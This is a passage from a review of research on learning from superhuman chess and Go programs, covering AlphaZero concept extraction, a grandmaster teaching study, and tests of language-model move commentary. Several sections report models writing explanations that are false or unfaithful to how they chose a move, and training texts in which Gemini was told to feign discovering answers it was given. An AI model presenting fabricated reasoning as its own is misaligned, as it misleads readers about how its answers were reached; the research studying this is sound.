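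Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drift in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. The deeper layers could therefore contain ideas people don't have, but the result doesn't prove this, because those layers may mostly be choosing a move.

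### From a line of play to a concept

At each layer, the network turns the position into a long list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 of them. A concept in their study is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as a direction, with high-scoring positions lying far along it.

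To find positions that might involve advanced ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score only about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one. The differences between the versions reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the search produces the line that AlphaZero chose and others that it considered and rejected. The researchers then looked for the simplest weights that score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step:

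$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here *v* is the list of weights, *z*⁺ holds the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ holds the activations after *t* moves of a rejected line that branches off at step *j*. The term ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimizing it pushes most weights to zero, so the concept uses few of the activations. The optimization problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

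Suppose a layer had only three activations. After the first and second moves of the chosen line they are (2, 1, 5) and (3, 1, 4), and on the rejected line they are (1, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 4). A weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the others gives the chosen line the higher score after both moves, 2 to 1 and then 3 to 1. As written, the formula would also accept a weight of zero on every activation, so a working version has to require that the chosen line score higher by some minimum amount.

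For plans that aim to prevent something, such as danger to the king, the researchers reversed the inequality so that the chosen line scores lower. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

Some combination of 16,384 weights will nearly always separate one good line from a few worse ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidate concepts fitted only a single position or repeated a known idea, so they needed a way to discard those.

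### Filtering by teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept from examples. For each concept, the researchers collected other positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. The student was a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training. They picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions, so that it played decent chess but hadn't yet learned the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

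One student trained on examples of a concept, and a second trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first student learned more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter compares each concept with human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the basic patterns of activation in each set. They then tried to rebuild the concept from *k* of the human patterns and from *k* of AlphaZero's:

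$$\text{novelty}(k) = \text{error}_{\text{human}}(k) - \text{error}_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

A concept passed the novelty filter if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately for every *k* tested. This filter removed a further 27.1%. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

In layer 19 of the network, AlphaZero's games also produced more independent patterns than human games (8,269 against 7,857). The positions themselves don't explain the difference, since they had slightly fewer independent patterns in AlphaZero's games (728 against 730). Schut and colleagues take this as evidence of knowledge that humans lack. It could also be a result of training, since the network learned only from its own games and may represent them in finer detail. A pattern can also be rare in human games because players know it and avoid it, perhaps because it is too risky under time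 pressure.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The filters can show that a program can learn a concept, but people learn differently, so Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, so at least one of them already knew the program's play well.

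The study had three phases, which the players did at home:

1. In about two hours, each player chose a move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. In about one hour, the player studied AlphaZero's lines for the same positions.
3. In another two hours, the player chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers randomly chose which positions to use before the lesson and which to use after it. Each player got different concepts, 13 in all, because nobody could tell beforehand which ones people could learn. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

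| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last player's result is slightly uncertain. The preprint gives a final score of 44%, or 7 of 16. The journal article lists 7 of 15 but still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which is consistent with a total of 16.

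All four players improved. If we treat the positions as independent, the overall rise of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40. Nearly half of the extra correct answers came from the first player, who had initially answered none correctly. Without that player, the score rises from 33% to 49%, which is not statistically significant.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error is too small to be consistent with the other figures. The changes across the 13 concepts are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11. With eight rises and two falls, their ordinary standard error must be at least about 0.32. At 0.32 the average gain would still be significant (*p* ≈ 0.02),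 but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12. A simpler test that compares only the numbers of rises and falls gives *p* = 0.11.

### A bishop that takes a detour

On one concept that the article describes in detail, a grandmaster improved from none of four positions correct to two of four. In one of the positions, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings a piece into the game. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This gives the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

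A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and comes out ahead, because the pawn's move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. With the pawn still on h7, the same trade would lose. Players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop at six together, so the trade looks bad by the usual count.

In another position for the same concept, White's king stands on b1. AlphaZero moves the queen to d2, which doesn't seem to threaten anything. One purpose is to prepare a later push of the pawn in front of White's king to b4, where Black can take it. Players normally leave such pawns unmoved to protect the king. The grandmaster missed the queen move. After seeing AlphaZero's line, they explained several of its advantages and called the plan "not natural".

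In both positions, a quiet move prepares an unusual sacrifice much later. It is harder to say what else the positions share, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection may not be obvious. They also found that the new concept was statistically related to the familiar concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but a player couldn't tell from this when to put a bishop on g5.

Two correct answers out of four are also weak evidence that the grandmaster learned the concept. A player with a steady 25% chance on every puzzle would go from none correct out of four to at least two about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, about one would show such a jump by luck.

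### Concepts that players didn't pick up

On five of the 13 concepts, players showed no improvement or got worse. The lesson consisted only of AlphaZero's lines, and some plans are hard to learn from a line alone. In one position from the article, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's exposed king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to defend. This slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage, but unlike with the two-move checkmate described earlier, a player who sees the line has to judge that from the positions it leads to.

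Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as another possible cause of poor results. After an hour of surprising solutions, a player might reject a move because it looks too simple.

A grandmaster could also understand AlphaZero's move and still reject it. In the preprint, one grandmaster objected that AlphaZero's choice was wrong in practical play. AlphaZero learned to find the best move against perfect replies, while people play opponents who get tired and run short of time. Even a world champion may prefer a slightly worse position that is easier to handle. The study counted such choices as mistakes. Measuring how much each answer reduced the player's winning chances would have distinguished sensible alternatives from blunders.

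### Did they learn concepts or learn what to expect?

The study had no group that took both tests without the lesson, or with a different one, so players could have improved just by getting used to the puzzles. The researchers chose positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a move other than the solution, so the obvious move was probably wrong more often than in a normal game. Suppose a player is undecided between the obvious move and two surprising ones, one of which is correct, and picks at random. If she realises that the obvious move is never the answer, her chance of being right rises from a third to a half, even though she hasn't learned any concept from the lesson.

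Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility. They argue that a lesson is less likely to prime top players than weaker ones to look for surprising ideas, because top players already do so routinely. They also say the size of the effect is unclear. Their argument is plausible, but in the bishop position a grandmaster with several minutes to think still chose the natural move. Natural moves are usually good in ordinary games, so even a world champion could benefit from learning that these puzzles are different.

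Two other details make it more likely that the training improved the players' chess generally, rather than teaching them specific concepts. First, the researchers never told the players which positions belonged to the same concept. To learn the concepts, a player would have had to work out the groups as well as the ideas, with three or four concepts mixed together and only four examples of each. Second, in the experiment with AI students, training on examples of one concept also improved play on random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so the chosen examples may have been good chess lessons regardless of the concept they illustrated.

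The human study needed a comparison like the one in the AI experiment, where one student learned from random positions. The researchers could have added a similar comparison without recruiting more players. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could also have tested each one on another player's concepts. If the players had improved just as much on concepts they hadn't studied, what they learned would have been general rather than specific to the concepts they were taught.

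The Lichess post raises a different doubt. Its author thinks that strong players often know the idea behind a move but miss an important detail later in the variation. Grandmasters know that provoking a pawn to h6 can weaken a king, but to prefer the bishop's detour in that position, they also had to see that the queen sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. Seeing this takes calculation, which Schut and colleagues had tried to exclude from their definition of superhuman knowledge.

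As a partial explanation, the researchers suggest that people's habits limit which ideas they consider in a given position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who never considers giving up the queen won't calculate what would happen afterward. Examples could therefore help by changing which moves players calculate, without improving how well they calculate. This would still be learning, and it might be useful in other games, but the study didn't track the players' later games.

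The study also didn't test whether the explanation itself helped. The players saw whole lines, without reasons in words. The researchers chose this format because chess players are familiar with it and it avoids the errors a generated description might contain. The grandmasters could supply reasons themselves, as one did for the queen move, but less experienced players probably couldn't. Measuring what the lines contributed would have required showing some players only AlphaZero's first move in each position.

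Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one. It does show that after studying AlphaZero's lines for an hour, four of the best players in the world matched its moves more often on new positions without its help, though the reason is still unknown.

### Teaching machine strategies with a comparison group

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested whether people can learn a strategy that they almost never find themselves. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed changed their score by −50 to +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only that route led to the links worth 400. People tend to avoid early losses, but a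 program could discover the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks.

The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. All later players were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from, copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks alone.

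In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups with programs, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In nine of these groups, people were still passing it on in the final generation, when everyone was learning from other people. Players in the final generation averaged 229 more points than those in the all-human groups. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, the journal version, reports that this difference was significant (*p* = 0.010).

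Brinkmann and colleagues had the comparison group that the chess study lacked, and they measured performance without the machine. Many players also understood the strategy they were using. In the later generations of the mixed groups, about 30% to 50% of players described it in writing, although they had learned it only by watching and copying moves.

However, this strategy was much easier to learn than AlphaZero's concepts. It fits in one sentence, and a learner who follows the demonstration can see the early loss and then the 400 points that make up for it. AlphaZero's bishop move helps White only many moves later, and only if Black pushes the pawn. In a simulation, Brinkmann and colleagues found that machines gave people a lasting advantage only when a strategy was hard for people to discover but not too hard to pass on. It also mattered that learners could recognise the best performers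 and choose to copy them. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system whose discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions.

### New words and a talking tutor

Been Kim, a co-author of the AlphaZero study, has since proposed ways to teach concepts that are harder to show. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts, because descriptions in existing words will lead them back to ideas they already have. In their demonstrations, they taught new words to a language model rather than to people. The words described the length and variety of the model's answers, so that people could control it more precisely.

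Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, give a new idea a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and take questions along the way. Schut and colleagues had suggested a simpler approach, in which players try their own move and see AlphaZero's reply. That would show them why their idea fails, which the lines in the study often didn't.

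Such a tutor would be harder to evaluate than a fixed set of puzzles because every conversation would be different. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes controlled comparisons difficult. They suggest using language models as simulated learners in early tests, but still consider it essential to measure whether real people do better at the task. Researchers have meanwhile begun to extract recurring ideas from engines and explain them in words, as in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026).

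### From chess to science

Scientists have begun looking for knowledge inside models of biology and medicine in a similar way. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) took a model trained on data about individual cells and extracted a reusable method for tracing how blood cells develop. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) translated features from models trained on clinical data into medical concepts and assessed whether they could lead to discoveries about disease. These projects aim to add to scientific knowledge, and a doctor or biologist might later learn from the results.

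People who learn from such a model may pick up patterns that don't hold in the real world. This risk is smaller in chess, because AlphaZero proved its strength by winning games and anyone can test its ideas on a board. A medical model, by contrast, may predict well by using a quirk of its data that has nothing to do with the disease. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the record so far mixed and points out that these methods explain the model, which may not work the way the world does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis to test with new data or experiments that don't depend on the model. A doctor who learned an untested pattern might get better at predicting the model's answers without diagnosing patients any more accurately.

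## Automatic explanations of chess and Go moves, and how they are tested

Chess and Go engines output moves, lines and scores without explaining them in words. Das and Chernova's method turns scores into sentences, but it is hard to use on engines built on neural networks. A language model can write fluent reasons for any move, but it usually plays far worse than an engine, and the reasons it gives may be unrelated to how it chose the move. In 2026 several research groups tried to combine engines with language models.

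### Good moves with wrong reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its choice. An explanation can be true without being faithful. For example, "This move attacks the rook" may be true even if the system chose the move for another reason.

In a tic-tac-toe example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), the board held two Xs, one O and six empty squares. The language model wrote that there were two Os and only one empty square, but it still chose the best move, so it probably didn't rely on its own description. In an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a chess model discussed moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, but then played a move from b2 to b3 that it hadn't mentioned.

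The same happens in Go, where *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) notes that models can choose good moves but explain them inaccurately and misuse Go terms. Other explanations are too vague to be useful. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a move that an expert would say cuts Black's stones apart. The model wrote that the move stopped Black's attack and gave White a solid base, which is roughly true but doesn't tell a learner about the cut. The researchers didn't reward the model for using Go terms correctly during reinforcement learning, because they knew of no language model that could judge this.

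Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured how often such commentary is false. They asked language models to explain 325 chess moves to an intermediate player and split the answers into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4". GPT-5.4 then checked each claim using Stockfish and programs that look up pieces, attacks and legal moves. For 125 of the moves, the researchers also counted how many ideas from expert commentary the model had mentioned. Four of the models wrote commentary both with and without access to the engine and the other programs:

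| Model | False claims, without tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, without tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The tools removed many false claims, but even the best model left out about 40% of the experts' ideas. Most statements contained several claims, and a single false one can mislead the reader. With the tools, the share of GPT-5.4's statements that were entirely correct rose only from 53.9% to 59.4%. Newer models may do better, but the true error rates for these models are probably higher than the table shows. Four chess players who reviewed a sample mostly agreed when the checker marked a claim false, but they also rejected many claims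 that it had accepted.

Simply asking a language model to grade the commentary works badly. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on 264 comments in which at least half of the claims were false, and it gave nearly 40% of them a high score for relevance.

### Training a language model on Stockfish's lines

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash chess puzzles together with Stockfish's solutions, and told it to write as if it were working out each answer for itself, which they call "feigned discovery". They trained a small language model on about 39,000 of these texts, then rewarded it whenever its first move matched Stockfish's.

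The small model could solve almost no puzzles at first. It solved 40.9% of 900 test puzzles after learning from the texts and 48.1% after further training with rewards. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the texts, solved 40.8% without Stockfish's help. In a smaller trial with 8,000 texts, accuracy was 20.1% when Gemini was told to pretend to discover the answer and 16.3% when it was not.

These texts describe reasoning that never took place. Stockfish had found the move by searching a huge number of positions, and Gemini already had the answer. The small model writes its reasons before its move, so they could influence what it plays. But the rewards depended only on the move, so a correct move earned the full reward even if the reasons given for it were false.

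Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning misses the real logic of hard puzzles. On the 100 hardest, accuracy fell from 26% to 22% with the rewards, although a drop that small could be due to chance. Researchers could test faithfulness directly by altering one of the stated reasons and seeing whether the model then chose a different move. Tang and colleagues instead treated an accurate first move as a sign of good reasoning, which the b2-to-b3 example shows is risky.

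### Connecting a language model to an engine

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model directly to the neural network of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The language model can use Leela's activations while it writes. The researchers first trained the connection with questions that a program could mark, such as which pieces can give check. They then showed the model about 15,000 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved it over seven rounds:

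1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that follows each of these moves.
3. A second language model merges the three explanations into one that tells why the best move beats the others.
4. The researchers discard the merged explanation if its line of play is worse than the original one, and train the model on the rest.

Each round teaches the model to state immediately what it previously found only by looking a move further ahead. Its estimated rating on the chess site Lichess rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. These estimates come from only 32 games per model, but the gap between the two models is large.

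The model's explanations seem worse than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly and avoided false statements. The new model's explanations scored 2.76, and Sol's own scored 3.61. Sol's scores may be biased towards its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also see a weakness in their method. If an explanation of a later position contains a false idea, that idea can remain after the merging and become part of the next round's training, because the final check compares only the moves.

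Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying Leela's move and adding reasons afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, the model chose a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time, which makes simple copying unlikely. But the model could still choose its own move and then justify it. The paper's example names the best move before explaining it. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the written explanation can't have led to the move, although the same internal calculation might have produced both.

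Some of what an engine represents may also be hard to put into words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares two versions of a chess language model, one that receives an engine's output as text and one that receives the engine's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The text version did worse, especially on tasks that required tracking a position over several moves. People can't read activations, so they may miss the same information.

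### Ideas that hold in other positions

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* doesn't try to describe what happened inside the engine. Its method looks for ideas that distinguish good positions from bad ones, whether or not the engine used them. Each idea, or motif, is a property that a position either has or lacks, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A language model writes the motif as a short program, and the researchers run it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. They measure

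$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{motif holds} \mid \text{winning}) - \Pr(\text{motif holds} \mid \text{losing})$$

The motif "ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference (Δ) of 56 percentage points. The method keeps motifs with a Δ above one percentage point, unless they mostly repeat a better motif.

To explain a move, the method has Stockfish play on from the position after the best move and again after a weaker one. It then picks motifs that are common in the positions following the best move and rare in those following the weaker one, and a language model puts them into a sentence. One Go motif compares how many stones each side has in groups that are close to capture.

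A motif can separate the two sets by accident. In one example, Black had a pawn on d6 after the best move but not after the weaker one. The pawn was still there after a later mistake lost the advantage, so it can't have been the reason for the advantage. The test therefore uses three groups of eight new positions: some that follow the best move, some that follow the weaker move, and some that follow the best move and a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

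| Game and model | Asked for motifs directly | With discovered motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Chess, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Chess, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Go, Claude Fable 5 | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Go, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.5% | 30.0% |

The method raised the average score of all eight models tested, in both games. But a score of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the explanations are right, or even that the motifs beat guessing. A program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%, more than any entry in the table, because it would get about half of each group right. Motifs, by contrast, tend to give the same answer for all the similar positions in a group, so when they fail on a group, they get most of it wrong.

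Other evidence suggests that higher scores do reflect useful chess knowledge. When the researchers used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two lines was better, judgments from the higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's more often. Fifteen chess masters also compared pairs of explanations and preferred the discovered motifs 59.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Two masters who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Even a clear preference wouldn't show that the explanations teach anything, since beginners in the experiment by Shymanski and colleagues rated empty reasons about as highly as useful ones.

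The researchers also ran this test on explanations made with the method from *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. Those explanations scored only 2.4%, but the method is designed to produce plans for playing a single position, and it did better when people used the plans.

### Thirty students with a written plan

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, from July 2026, starts with a small tree of moves. Stockfish supplies its best move at each of the player's turns and the opponent's three strongest replies. OpenAI's o3 model then turns the tree into a short description that a player can follow.

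Thirty university students each solved 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. They received no strategy for ten of the puzzles, the book's solution for another ten, and o3's description for the rest. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared equally often in each condition. A student's score was Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play would have scored 0.722.

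In the main comparison, the researchers considered three possible replies each time the opponent moved, and followed the one that the student handled worst. They also scored the same answers against only the engine's preferred reply:

| How the opponent replied | No strategy | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of three replies for the student | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Engine's preferred reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |

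Both kinds of description helped. The human-written ones helped slightly more when the opponent could leave the expected line, and the model-written ones helped more when the opponent stayed on it. The paper suggests that o3 explained the expected line well but prepared students less well for other replies.

For one puzzle, the book explains in a sentence that White temporarily gives up the queen and wins it back with a knight fork. A student who understands this can look for the fork whatever Black does. The o3 description lists answers to three replies, but it wrongly identifies the knight that the queen captures on d5 as a pawn. One participant pointed out that o3's descriptions could contain such errors.

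This explanation is plausible, but the differences between the two kinds of description are small. Students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so with 30 students, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.03 if the scores are independent. The average score with human-written descriptions was 0.018 higher in the first row and 0.031 lower in the second, so chance could explain both results. The gains over no strategy, 0.094 and 0.076 in the main comparison, are more convincing.

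The experiment also doesn't show that the reasons helped, because both descriptions contained the moves themselves and no group saw the moves without an explanation. The descriptions stayed on the screen throughout each puzzle, so the scores measure assisted performance. Students with o3's description still fell well short of perfect play against the engine's preferred reply, although the description was meant to tell them what to do.

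### Language models as stand-in learners

Testing each student took up to two hours, so most of the paper's experiments used a language model as the player instead. The model receives a position and a description, chooses moves, and is scored the same way as the students. This measures whether the description contains information the model can use to play better.

On the students' puzzles, o3 gave partly the same answer as the students:

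| How the opponent replied | No strategy | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of three replies for o3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |
| Engine's preferred reply only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

Like the students, o3 benefited from both kinds of description and did better with the model-written ones against the engine's preferred reply. But in the main comparison, o3 again did better with the model-written descriptions, while the students did slightly better with the human-written ones. Testing only o3 would have led to the wrong conclusion about which kind helped these students more. o3 had also written the model-written descriptions itself, so they may suit it better than they suit a person.

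The results also depend on which model plays. In one test on 100 other puzzles, o3 wrote descriptions using only the names of the relevant ideas, such as "fork". These descriptions raised the score of a weaker OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.195 to 0.475, but raised o3's own score only from 0.622 to 0.648. The improvement came partly from moves that o3 had added from its own knowledge of chess, which can help a weak player even when a stronger one already knows them.

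Stand-ins such as o3 make it easier to run comparisons that the student experiment lacked. On the same 100 puzzles, o3 scored 0.851 when it received the engine's tree of moves as raw data and 0.813 when it received a description of the tree. Putting the tree into words therefore did not help o3. People might find the raw data much harder to use, so this result doesn't show whether a description would help them.

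A stand-in also can't show whether a person would remember the idea a week later, or would bother to read a long description. Kim and colleagues suggested using simulated learners for early tests of a tutor, which seems sensible. But success with a stand-in doesn't guarantee success with people. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study didn't pick up every concept they were taught, although programs had already learned all of them.

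### Moves that a weaker player can follow up

Even a perfect explanation may not help if the recommended move leads to a position the player can't handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether a strong program could choose moves that suit a weaker partner. They consider a move interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective follow-up, even if nobody can explain the move in words.

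In one of their games, each team had a strong player and a weak one. Before every move, a coin toss decided which teammate would play it, and they couldn't consult each other. The weak player was Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of people with a given rating on Lichess. Most tests used the version for players rated 1100, who are better than only about a fifth of the site's users.

The best of the new partners considered who might play the next two moves. Suppose one move gives its team a 90% chance of winning if the strong player continues but only 40% if the weak player does, while a second move gives 75% and 65%. The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the first move averages 65% and the second 70%. The new partner would therefore choose the second move, whereas an ordinary engine would choose the first.

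Teams with this partner scored 66.5% against teams that paired Leela with the same version of Maia, counting a draw as half a win. The partner scored only 14% when it played alone against Leela. Teams with two other partners, designed differently, also beat Leela's team (56.5% and 55%), though these partners lost badly to Leela on their own. In a second game, the strong player chose which type of piece to move and Maia chose the move. Teams with each of the three partners again beat Leela's team.

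Some of this success came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team rather than from helping the weaker teammate. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its teammate scored 57%. The second figure is more relevant to teaching, and it still shows that a weaker program can be a better partner than Leela.

The partner also had to suit the right level of player. These are the scores against Leela's team when both teams had a weak player of the rating shown:

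| Partner | With players rated 1100 | With players rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two moves ahead, designed for 1100 | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| Looks two moves ahead, designed for 1900 | 55.0% | 65.5% |
| Searches using Maia's own choices, designed for 1100 | 56.5% | 41.5% |
| Searches using Maia's own choices, designed for 1900 | 51.0% | 50.0% |

Three of the four partners did better at the level they were designed for, and the fourth did about equally well at both. Partners designed for weak players could do badly in games with stronger ones. Hamade and colleagues suggest this was because these partners took risks to set traps that the stronger players didn't fall for.

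These results suggest that advice should account for what the user can do next, and that the engine's best move may not be the best one to recommend. One of the grandmasters had objected to an AlphaZero move for a similar reason. But Hamade and colleagues tested moves, not explanations, and their weak players were programs that imitate people. The experiments don't show whether easier moves or simpler reasons would help real beginners or improve their play afterwards.

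A chess tutor may need to account for the kinds of mistakes its pupil tends to make, as well as her rating. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong but made different kinds of mistakes, the best partner's score fell from 66.5% to 44%.

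## What happened to professional Go and chess players

Experiments with students and beginners last a few months at most, but records of professional games go back decades. These records measure unassisted performance, because official matches forbid help from a program. If professionals choose better moves after strong programs become available, they have probably learned something while studying. The records don't show what each player studied, so researchers have to infer the cause from who improved and when.

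### Two releases, 19 months apart

Go players happened to see the moves of a superhuman program before they could see how such a program evaluated a position. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) makes use of this delay.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind did not release the program, so other players could study its moves but had to guess at the plans behind them. In October 2017 an open-source program called Leela Zero came out, and players could run it themselves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier version of the paper, describe what the study tools built around it could show for any position:

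- the moves the program thought promising, with a winning probability for each
- the line it expected after each of them
- both players' current chances of winning
- how much a player would lose by choosing some other move, and how the program would punish it.

Leela Zero gave no reasons in words, so its explanations consisted of sequences of moves and numbers. Shin and colleagues call these the program's "reasoning process", as opposed to its "actions".

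### The gap on 1.3 million moves

The researchers collected 1,357,523 moves from official matches between Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Leela Zero then chose its own move in each position. In symbols, the human-AI gap for a player's *k*th move is

$$\Delta_k = V(\text{position after the program's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move})$$

where *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. Suppose a player makes four moves and her opponent always replies perfectly:

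| Move | Chance after the program's choice | Chance after her move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 61% | 1 |
| 3 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| 4 | 52% | 50% | 2 |

Her average gap is 3 percentage points, but three of her four moves have a gap of 2 points or less. The real data are skewed in the same way. The average gap was 3.52 points, but half of all moves had a gap of 1.68 points or less.

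The measure seems to reflect how well someone plays. Winners had slightly smaller gaps than losers (3.43 compared with 3.88 in the 2020 version). In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match and later confessed. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other matches.

After AlphaGo's victory, the average gap among Korean professionals hardly changed. The gap fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, but mostly in each player's first 50 moves. Professionals played no closer to the program in moves 51 to 140 than they had before AlphaGo.

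### Players in the army

Other things could have improved Korean Go in those years, so Shin and colleagues looked for players who could not use the new programs at first. South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Some professionals were serving when the programs came out and had no access to them for at least six months.

After Leela Zero's release, the gap was significantly lower in most months among players with access, but significantly different in only one month among conscripts. Conscripts could play in at most one tournament a month, though, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed in so few games.

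The 2020 version compares the two groups directly, by estimating how much more the gap changed for players with access than for conscripts. The intervals here follow from its standard errors:

| Period | Extra change in the gap for players with access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero | −0.08 points | −0.34 to +0.18 |
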